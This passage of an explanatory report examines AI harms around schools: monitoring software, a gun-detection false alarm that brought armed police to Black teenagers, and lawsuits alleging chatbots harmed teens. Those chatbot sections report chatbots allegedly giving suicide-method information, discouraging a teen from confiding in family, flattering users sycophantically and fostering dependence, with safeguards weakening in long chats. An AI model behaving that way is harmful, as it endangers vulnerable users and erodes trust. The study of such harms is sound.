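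A proper test would compare many districts that bought monitoring with similar ones that did not, because suicide is too rare for researchers to learn much from one district's figures. It should also compare monitoring with other uses of the money. Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote the RAND study, pointed out that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

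Owasso, the Oklahoma district where Reiland was a student, received 168 harassment alerts in the 2023–24 school year. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager there, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The district had plenty of warnings from both families and software, though one death does not prove that monitoring fails.

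### The lawsuit in Lawrence

The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023. Gaggle then flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' school accounts. Deepfake Watch reports that one was of girls in tank tops. Students who had kept copies showed that the alarm was false, and the district later adjusted the settings.

Editors of the student newspaper, The Budget, also objected that the software could read reporters' notes and drafts. Schneider (2026) writes in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that administrators agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students say they never did. The school board renewed the contract in July 2024 even though the students' lawyer had demanded that it stop, according to The Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025).

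In August 2025 nine current and former students sued the district for violating their constitutional rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. The Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025) reported that they soon accused school leaders of suppressing coverage of the lawsuit. The principal denied restricting student journalists, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital surveillance with new vendor*.

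That autumn the district told the court that it had stopped using Gaggle, but did not mention that it had started using ManagedMethods, a similar program. The new contract cost $14,700 a year. The school board has to vote only on contracts of $20,000 or more, so the public had no meeting at which to object.

The district argued that the switch should end the case. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed because the district was still doing what the students had complained about. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she let the constitutional claims against the district continue but dismissed those of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitored them. She later ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for delaying their public records requests. A jury trial is due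 in January 2027.

### How an image of a boy's hand brought armed police

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. Eight police officers arrived, several with their guns drawn. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' complaint, which says the officers made the four Black teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. When the officers found no weapon, one of them said, "It's the Omnilert," referring to the school's AI surveillance system.

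Omnilert sells software that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's staff check the most likely matches and send an alert to the school. In Baltimore County, the district's safety officials then decide whether to cancel the alert or call the police. *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025) gives the times, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds details from the complaint and a state investigation.

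| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert. The software had put the chance of a gun at 90 per cent, according to the complaint, and the company's staff had checked the image |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative saw no threat and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
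| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The software and Omnilert's staff made the first mistake. The district's reviewers corrected it within two minutes, but the alert became dangerous because the correction did not reach the people who acted on it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, The Banner reported. The principal opened the notification on a phone and enlarged the image, which could make a user miss the separate text message cancelling the alert.

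District rules told principals to take any concern to the central safety office. The principal described trying to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it could not give the inspector general attendance records. The software had only flagged an object as a possible gun, but by the time the message reached the officers, it had become a report of an armed person.

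Human review, often proposed as the remedy for AI mistakes, made no difference to Allen at Kenwood, even though the district's reviewers did their job well. A cancellation that replaced the original alert on every phone would probably have helped more than another reviewer.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, reasoning that it detects objects and does not use race. But a program that does not use race can still make more mistakes about one group, so investigators would need to compare its false alerts across groups. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white teenagers, and investigators could not answer that by testing the software.

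### What gun detection catches and misses

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

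The students say in their complaint that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. Matthews notes that this claim goes further than the inspector general did, since some alerts were for replica guns or objects worth a closer look. Because guns in schools are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts. That may be acceptable if each alert takes a minute of a safety official's time, but not if it can send armed officers to a group of teenagers.

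The software can also miss real guns. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the software had not detected the handgun before the shooting and that the company had not properly disclosed how much detection depends on lighting, distance and camera position. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

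Supporters can also point to successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a detection system in one district identified six real firearms. Baltimore County officials gave councilman Julian Jones examples of alerts that they said had helped prevent "bad outcomes", but the public statement describes none of them. Finding six guns is a serious benefit if nobody would otherwise have noticed them in time. To judge the benefit, a school would need to know how staff usually find guns and how many false alerts the system also produced.

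### Did the word "safety" make the harms harder to raise?

Officials defended both kinds of product as ways to keep children safe. When the Lawrence board discussed Gaggle in July 2024, board member Anne Costello said, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." A Vancouver principal said he did not think anyone could "put a price on protecting students". After the Kenwood incident, Baltimore County's schools said that Omnilert had worked as intended, which was true only in that it had found a possible threat and sent it to people for review.

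Critics mostly talked about issues other than safety. The Lawrence students sued over speech and searches, and the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, objected that monitoring programs had flagged visits to the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. Hardly anyone on either side used the terms "AI ethics" or "AI safety". Arguing on other grounds put critics at a disadvantage, because they seemed to be asking parents to accept more danger for more privacy. Dacia Foster, a mother in Vancouver, was upset that the district had exposed students' writing, but added that she would like to "avoid a school shooting or suicide".

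Calling the products safety tools also seems to have discouraged people from checking them. The officials whom Bryan and Lurye asked did not even measure whether students became safer. The error rates in Lawrence and Baltimore County came from reporters and a state investigator.

But the label was only one obstacle. CDT's *Hidden harms* found that schools monitor students partly because they believe the law requires it, and Patterson warned that a school could be liable if it missed a threat. A district with those worries would probably buy the software whatever it was called. Secrecy mattered at least as much, since people cannot object to a program they have never heard of. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher who did not know the school was testing Gaggle promised a student that an assignment about mental health would be confidential. Gaggle then alerted officials to what the student had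 written.

Durham is also the best evidence so far for Selwyn's suggestion that naming a harm can change the response to it. A former student described the broken promise to the school board, and an advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle, although most staff in the pilot had found it helpful. The Lawrence students described how they had been harmed just as plainly, but their board renewed the contract.

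The Kenwood students filed a civil rights lawsuit in November 2026, in which they also criticise the safety product as unsafe. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports their claim that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want damages and a court order barring the schools and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate training and a reliable way to verify alerts.

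## Chatbots accused of harming teenagers

Megan Garcia of Florida lost her teenage son to suicide after he had spent months talking to a chatbot, as did Matthew and Maria Raine of California. Both families sued the companies behind the chatbots, and many others have since sued too. Critics in these cases also use the word "safety", which in the monitoring and gun-detection cases was used mostly by the sellers. By 2026, "AI safety" had become a common name for protecting children from chatbots.

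### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, is an app for chatting with artificial characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that early stage of the case.

Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, but also to ones that posed as a teacher and a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were sexual. Within months he had become withdrawn and left his basketball team, and his schoolwork later suffered. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024, the character he thought he loved urged him to "come home", and he died moments later.

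Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She argued that the app was defective, that the company had been negligent, and that nobody had warned her of the danger. The defendants replied that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, and that the law on defective products did not apply because the app was a service. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. According to the Free Speech Center, the defence lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, and the company said it wanted to offer a space that was "engaging and safe".

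In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She ruled that the app counted as a product to the extent that the harm came from its design, such as its failure to check ages, rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the characters' output was speech. She also allowed claims against Google, whose technology and computing services the app allegedly relied on.

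The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this "an extremely dangerous ruling for the entire AI industry". He thinks that strings of words are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. His second point is persuasive for some features, such as a character's stutter to seem nervous, which is both a design choice and part of what the character says. It is less persuasive for a missing age check or button for reporting problems. On age checks, Goldman wrote that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring them online. But a month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. The government can therefore require some age checks, though a general-purpose chatbot is harder to restrict than pornography.

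No jury considered these arguments. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case. According to Clare Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the founders joined the settlement and the defendants also settled four other cases. The May 2025 ruling decided which claims a family may bring, but it did not establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

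### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the complaint his parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025, he later confided in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and offered to help him write a farewell note. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. Adam died in April 2025, aged 16. In an amended complaint, his parents added that OpenAI had at first instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later instructed them to keep the conversation going instead.

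In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and banned use for self-harm.

The argument about terms of use is weak on its own, because a company that does not check ages can expect teenagers to ignore the rule. The 100 referrals matter more, but they support both sides. ChatGPT's safeguards evidently worked many times, but this also means that the system repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

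The Raines' case was apparently still undecided in December 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines had filed theirs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still finding out whether the company can be held legally responsible.

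A newer case involves a school more directly. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a couple in North Carolina allege that Google's chatbot Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and "coached" a suicide plot. They say she used Gemini on a laptop issued by her school, whereas Adam's school had no part in his choice of chatbot. The case reached a federal court in California in November 2026.

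### Why a chatbot might make a crisis worse

One explanation is how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot to give answers that this program scores highly. People often like to be agreed with, so the chatbot can learn to agree, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) showed that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed their mistake to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

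That update came out about two weeks after Adam died, so it cannot have affected him, but it showed that the fault was real and that a company could make it worse by accident. A chatbot that overpraises the first draft of a student's essay may do little harm, but someone who writes that nobody would miss them needs to be contradicted.

Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might point to a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke the company's rules after many more messages. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Early in a conversation, little in the text leads the model away from its safety training. After hundreds of intimate or despairing messages, it may be most likely to continue in the same tone. A tester who sends only one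 alarming message in a new chat will miss this problem.

Chatbot memory carries personal details from one conversation to the next. The Raines say that it helped ChatGPT become Adam's closest confidant. Garcia (2025) complained to a Senate committee about chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Memory could also help users, because a chatbot with a record of an earlier crisis could respond more carefully. Its effect depends largely on whether the company uses the record to protect users or to keep them talking.

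Garcia's complaint puts more emphasis on how human the characters seemed. They said "Uhm", displayed moving dots as if typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Users can become attached to a character they know is artificial, as readers do with characters in novels, but a chatbot character also replies to them, at any hour.

Age checks determine who encounters these features. App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024, and Garcia says the company did not confirm users' ages. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate ages from how people used ChatGPT. Such a program can mistakenly give a teenager the adult version or restrict an adult who writes like a teenager, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

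### How often chatbots respond badly

According to JURIST, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. Among that many people, some will die by suicide even if the chatbot does nothing to encourage them, and others may be alive because it told them to call someone. Even when a transcript shows that a chatbot replied badly, it cannot show what the user would have done otherwise, so the lawsuits are poor evidence of how common the harm is.

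Tests with invented users are better for measuring the quality of chatbots' replies. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues sent 25 chatbots messages from imaginary teenagers in crises such as suicidal thoughts or sexual assault. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately about 83 per cent of the time, while companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, did so about 22 per cent of the time. Many companion apps are built on the same kinds of language model as the assistants, so the gap suggests that the product's design matters a great deal.

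OpenAI published its own figures that month. A revised GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the version it replaced. OpenAI also reported more than 95 per cent reliability in long conversations. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test. Multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by 1.2 million would not give a sound estimate of the number of bad replies, because the company chose unusually hard cases. Newer models have since replaced those described in both sets of results.

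### An accident or a business decision?

Sycophancy closely resembles the faults that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. Designers want a chatbot that is good for its users but train it on users' approval, and people in distress can approve of replies that are bad for them. Safeguards that weaken are a similar problem, since a system that behaves well in short tests behaves worse in conditions its makers tested less. Both problems are familiar subjects in AI safety, even in the narrow sense, because a model that tells people what they want to hear is also harder to supervise.

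The case fits AI ethics just as well, because it concerns a commercial product and people who are easily hurt by it. According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI's founders asked Google to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, while they still worked there, and Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness. Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to the chatbot's words, and they quoted Stochastic Parrots, an AI ethics paper, to explain why. The founders left and launched their own app. In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehired the founders.

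The two fields would disagree mainly about what kind of failure this is. If agreeable answers are an unwanted side effect of training, engineers should find better ways to train. If a company knows about them and accepts them because flattered users stay longer, better training methods will not be enough, because the company has little reason to use them. The families and the states allege the second. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update is some evidence against that allegation, but a company could reject flattery that users find ridiculous and keep a milder kind that they enjoy.

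Whichever explanation is right, researchers in both fields were slow to study the problem, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count showed.

### How "AI safety" came to mean protecting children

State officials took up the subject of children and chatbots, which was outside the federal institute's duties. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, using the researchers' technical term "sycophantic" in a consumer-protection demand. They asked for independent audits and for procedures to report incidents, much as companies report security breaches.

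Two states already had laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule about suicidal thoughts. It also requires break reminders and measures against sexual content for users the company knows are children, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Governor Newsom signed it but vetoed a stricter bill, which he feared would effectively ban such chatbots for children.

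The laws address some of the alleged faults better than others. A reminder every three hours may interrupt the illusion that the chatbot is a human friend, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers less agreeable. California's extra protections apply only when a company *knows* that a user is a child, so a company that never checks has fewer duties. A rule about suicidal thoughts covers all users, but its value depends on whether the safeguards still work after months of conversation.

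Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, in keeping with Gage's observation that Trump's supporters take "safety" to mean protecting children. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also say that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections for different ages and wanted to work with the states.

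Much of this comes from earlier lawsuits against social media companies, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the claims closely resemble those Meta settled in August. But the states also drew on AI safety in the narrow sense, including concerns about loss of control. They cited OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that the company had only pretended to be careful. They also cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of such agents.

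Campaigners also adopted the label "AI safety". Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the people suing OpenAI, lists "AI Safety" first among the issues it works on and lists "Human Rights" separately. In September 2026, a meeting at the United Nations General Assembly focused on AI safety for children. In *An Educator Banned Social Media in Her School Years Ago*, Klein (2026) interviewed one participant, Erin Mote, a former school leader whom the magazine Education Week introduced as an "AI safety expert". During the same General Assembly session, Amodei addressed the Security Council about AI by video link. A few years earlier, people would more likely have used "AI safety expert" for someone like him.

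### What the label made easier

The families, the states and the companies described the same conversations in different terms, and they rarely used the word "ethics". Garcia called the app a defective product, and the states called OpenAI's claims of safety false. Character.AI's lawyers spoke of speech and services, while OpenAI's lawyers spoke of misuse.

The word "safety" suited the people suing because the law already had ways to deal with unsafe products. A family that claims a product is defective does not have to show that the company meant harm. Under strict liability, which Garcia wanted the court to apply, it does not have to prove carelessness either. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, objects that courts see the victims of a technology but not the people it helps, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. That is a real danger with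 chatbots, since nobody sues over a suicide that a chatbot helped prevent. But the company, unlike a family, has the conversation records and can run tests, and making it pay for defects would give it a reason to look for them.

The safety label also led people to check the chatbots themselves, which they had rarely done with school monitoring products. AI companies already had staff testing models for dangerous behaviour, and those staff could add conversations with distressed teenagers to their tests. Legislators could support child safety even if they disagreed about the risks of extinction or discrimination from AI.

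Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after legal and public pressure. JURIST reports that Character.AI introduced safety features, including parental controls, after a series of cases, and later stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. As in Durham, naming the harm seems to have helped bring about changes, though here the parents named it by suing for damages. The changes alone do not show that fewer teenagers have died.

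### What child protection left out

A focus on children leaves out adults, who can also become dependent on a chatbot or delusional while using one. Some of the suits against OpenAI concern such harms. The focus can also hide differences between children. A model that detects despair in standard English may miss it in Arabic or teenage slang. This would be a quality-of-service harm, and an average score would not reveal it. A ban on open-ended chats prevents the worst conversations but also removes something lonely teenagers may have valued, and some will look for an app with fewer safeguards.

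Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing in October 2026 led to a separate dispute over privacy. The company's chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the app and its users' data, but Rijo (2026) found none of them in the 48-page standard contract for buyers (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Those protections would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

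In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million. Users' accounts and chat histories would go to the new owner, except those of under-18s. But the company can exclude only users it has identified as under 18, so a 15-year-old who had claimed to be an adult could have years of private conversations sold. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

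## What education guidance means by "ethical" and "safe" AI

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine used chatbots that no school had chosen for them. When a school does choose the software, its staff can turn to official guidance on "ethical" or "safe" AI, but guidance under either label can cover both ethics and safety. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), a course for school staff in England, lists ethics as one of four main risks, alongside safeguarding, data and intellectual property. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) treat safety as one part of ethics. The Commission promotes the guidelines as a guide to using AI in an "ethical, responsible and safe way".

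It is more useful to ask which harms each document covers, who has to act, and whether anyone checks.

### Advice to governments and teachers

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, has issued the guidance with the widest reach. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Recommendation calls for strict requirements when AI monitors learners, assesses their abilities or predicts their behaviour. It also calls for people to be able to ask a human to review a decision that affects their rights. In 2023 UNESCO added guidance on chatbots, which recommends a minimum age of 13 for using them independently. Neither document is legally binding on governments, and a student cannot use either one to overturn a grade.

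The European Commission first published its guidelines in 2022 and revised them after chatbots spread through schools. It launched the revised version on 5 March 2026, according to ETUCE's *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026). ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, belonged to the expert group behind the guidelines.

The guidelines are non-binding advice for teachers and school leaders. They warn that AI is not neutral when it grades work or recommends what a student should learn next, that programs may collect students' clicks and key presses without clear consent, and that general-purpose chatbots may lack safeguards suitable for schools. In the foreword, the commissioner Roxana Mînzatu calls teachers "uniquely placed to act as ethical guardians for their students".

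Judging whether an AI program suits its educational purpose is a lot to ask of teachers. The European Commission acknowledges that developers used to do this and that the job is shifting to teachers as schools adopt general-purpose AI. A teacher who suspects that a program marks down children who write in dialect may have only thirty essays to check, while the company could test thousands.

### What the EU AI Act bans and regulates

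The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding. It bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission gives several examples of how the ban works:

- A school may not use emotion recognition to judge whether students are interested and paying attention.
- It may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden material, provided that the software does not also judge whether they are anxious.
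- A student may choose to use a language app that recognises emotions at home, but a school may not require it.

The ban would probably cover the software in Selwyn's example that treats a steady gaze as a sign of attention. It would not cover programs like Gaggle, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as faces and voices, and Gaggle scans what students write. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm. This second ban could apply to some chatbots, though a family would have to show more than a few bad replies.

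Other uses are "high-risk", meaning legal but subject to duties. In education, these include deciding on admissions, grading students and watching for cheating during tests. Companies must manage the risks and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it. Systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that only sorts incoming documents, are exempt.

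The European Commission's guidelines also list "behavioural monitoring" as high-risk, but the Act mentions only monitoring during tests. The high-risk rules therefore may not cover a program that scans students' messages all year, or an AI detector that a teacher runs on homework.

The Act might not have covered Ofqual's model either, even if England had still been in the EU. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, but people chose Ofqual's formula. Even if the Act had applied, an explanation alone would not have corrected a grade like the biology student's.

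Under the Act, national authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. But companies generally assess their own high-risk education systems before selling them. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

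### England's product safety standards

England's rules are more specific about chatbots than any of these. The Department for Education first published them on 22 January 2025 as "expectations". The current version, *Generative AI* product safety standards, dates from 19 January 2026 and has new sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Davies (2026) wrote in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflected what students had said in a consultation. He suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new standards.

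Several standards address faults that families alleged in the chatbot lawsuits. Filters should work throughout a conversation. Products should not flatter students, claim to have feelings, try to form a relationship with students or make remarks such as "No one else will understand". They should also have time limits that students cannot bypass.

Under the section on cognitive development, a chatbot should by default offer hints before answers and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. It should also record how often students ask it to do their thinking for them and report this to teachers.

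These protections require extensive monitoring. Products should log what students type, measure how long each student uses them, and look for signs of distress, including "night-time usage spikes" and phrases such as "no one will help". They should alert the school's safeguarding lead to worrying patterns. A company that sells a homework chatbot therefore has to build in monitoring like Gaggle's. A student who works at night because the house is noisy during the day could look like a student in crisis.

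To limit the intrusion, the Department for Education says that companies should store as little data as possible and let only authorised staff see it, and that reports on emotional engagement should not directly reveal what students wrote. But its standards do not cap the rate of false alarms or require companies to publish their rates, although schools in Kansas found that most of their alerts were non-issues.

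The standards are also vague about grading. Companies should test products with a diverse range of users, and the department reminds them of the Equality Act, but the standards include no specific test for fair marking and no rule for software that detects cheating. Because they cover only generative AI, they would not apply to a gun detector or a formula like Ofqual's.

### From voluntary standards to certification

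The standards do not name a body to check whether products comply. In April 2026 an MP asked whether schools and parents had to consent before primary pupils received AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace. The minister Olivia Bailey replied that safety was "the top priority" and referred to the standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

Other laws fill only part of the gap. The London School of Economics wrote in a press release that educational technology is exempt from the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on online harm to children. But the Department for Education says the Act covers AI services that let users share content with one another or search live websites. On either account, a tutoring program that does neither could fall outside the Act.

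The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, wanted Parliament to make EdTech standards compulsory and to require independent evidence that products help children learn. Its *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticised ministers for rejecting compulsory standards and offering only to "consider consulting" on certification. Baroness Smith, the minister in the debate, answered that whether a tool improves learning is "not a universal yes or no question". She was right that the answer can vary between classrooms, but that is a reason to test products in many of them.

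The government later agreed to consult. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the department invited people to submit examples of chatbots that met the standards, broke them or fell somewhere in between. The chatbots had to be imaginary. Such examples could help companies interpret the standards, but they would not show a head teacher whether the chatbot already on the school's laptops complied.

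By November the plan was firmer. Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the Department for Education would run a scheme itself, and that ministers might make participation compulsory if too few companies joined. The scheme would cover chatbots and other products, such as filtering tools and pupil record systems, and would focus on whether they were safe.

The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that existing certification schemes rely heavily on documents supplied by the companies, with little independent verification of how products behave. A government scheme could have the same weakness, depending on how the department checks products. The department also encourages schools to use AI, so it would be promoting products while judging their safety.

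### How the documents treat four kinds of harm

The table compares the documents on the harms in the school cases.

| | UNESCO | European Commission's guidelines | EU AI Act | England's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair grading | Strict requirements for AI that assesses learners | A warning that AI grading is not neutral | High-risk, with a right to an explanation | General testing, but no rule on marking |
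| False accusation | Human review of decisions that affect people's rights | Examples of exam monitoring that the Act allows | High-risk during tests; doubtful for homework | No rule on cheating detectors |
| Intrusive monitoring | Strict requirements for monitoring learners | A warning about data collected without clear consent | A ban on inferring emotions from biometric data | Limits on storage and access, but products must monitor students |
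| Harmful chatbot conversations | A minimum age of 13 for independent use | A warning that general chatbots may lack safeguards | A ban on harmfully exploiting children's vulnerability | Detailed rules on flattery, attachment and distress |
| Who must act | Governments | Teachers and school leaders | Companies and schools | Companies |
| Who checks | Nobody with power to enforce it | Nobody | National authorities, though companies mostly assess their own products | Nobody until certification begins |

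False accusations of cheating get the least attention in education guidance, even though students have lost visas, marks and years of study because of them. One reason may be that schools buy cheating detectors to protect themselves from dishonest students, so the people who write guidance think of cheating as the problem. The strongest protections in the guidance are against harmful chatbot conversations, which have also attracted lawsuits and much publicity.

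### What teachers and software makers worry about

Teachers might have drawn up a different list of harms. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 educators, including teachers, counsellors and administrators, and six people who worked for different makers of educational software. Almost all the interviews took place in the United States. Each of the six products used language models or was about to, and had at least 10,000 active student users.

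The software makers concentrated on toxic or biased content, leaks of private information, and invented facts, all faults they could find in a model's output. They used automatic filters and human moderators, and some limited the length of chats or had staff review the material before students saw it. One explained the commercial risk: "I only need one student or one teacher to tweet" about something inappropriate.

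Educators knew about these faults too, but many felt able to deal with them. They checked material before using it, taught students to verify facts, or turned a biased answer into a lesson. They were less sure what to do about the wider effects of AI on schools. The table shows how many people Harvey and colleagues list as raising each of these concerns unprompted.

| Concern | Educators (of 23) | Software makers (of 6) |
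|---|---|---|
| More work for teachers | 17 | 0 |
| Less learning | 15 | 5 |
| Less say for teachers over the tools they use | 11 | 0 |
| Weaker social development | 7 | 0 |
| Wider inequality | 5 | 0 |

The software makers cared about learning, though they disagreed about how to measure it. The gap is in the other four rows. Teachers spent their own time working out which products were good, and some of the training available to them came from the companies selling the products. One teacher worried that rich districts would buy the best tools while struggling ones went without.

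Part of the gap comes from the questions, because Harvey and colleagues asked the software makers about their own products and the educators about tools they had used in class. Someone discussing the faults of a maths tutor has little reason to mention how districts pay for software. The six software makers are also too few to represent an industry, and most of the educators already had a positive opinion of language models. Still, 17 educators complained about their workload without being prompted, and guidance that makes teachers responsible for vetting software would add to it.

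The interviews also include what may be a false accusation. A student's programme wanted to expel her after a detector scored her work as 98 per cent AI-generated. She said she had written it in Chinese, translated it with Google and corrected it with Grammarly, a writing program. Harvey and colleagues classify the subject as "academic dishonesty", so their list of harms includes cheating but not being wrongly accused of it. Ten educators said they relied on intuition to spot AI writing, compared with three who used detectors. Relying on intuition avoids the detector's mistakes, but teachers can also misjudge students' work.

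On privacy, two educators feared that a student would tell a chatbot about abuse instead of telling an adult who could help, a concern that most data rules do not cover. England's requirement to alert the safeguarding lead directly addresses this, and it makes the case for monitoring stronger than a list of privacy risks would suggest.

### Arguments about "safe" and "responsible" AI

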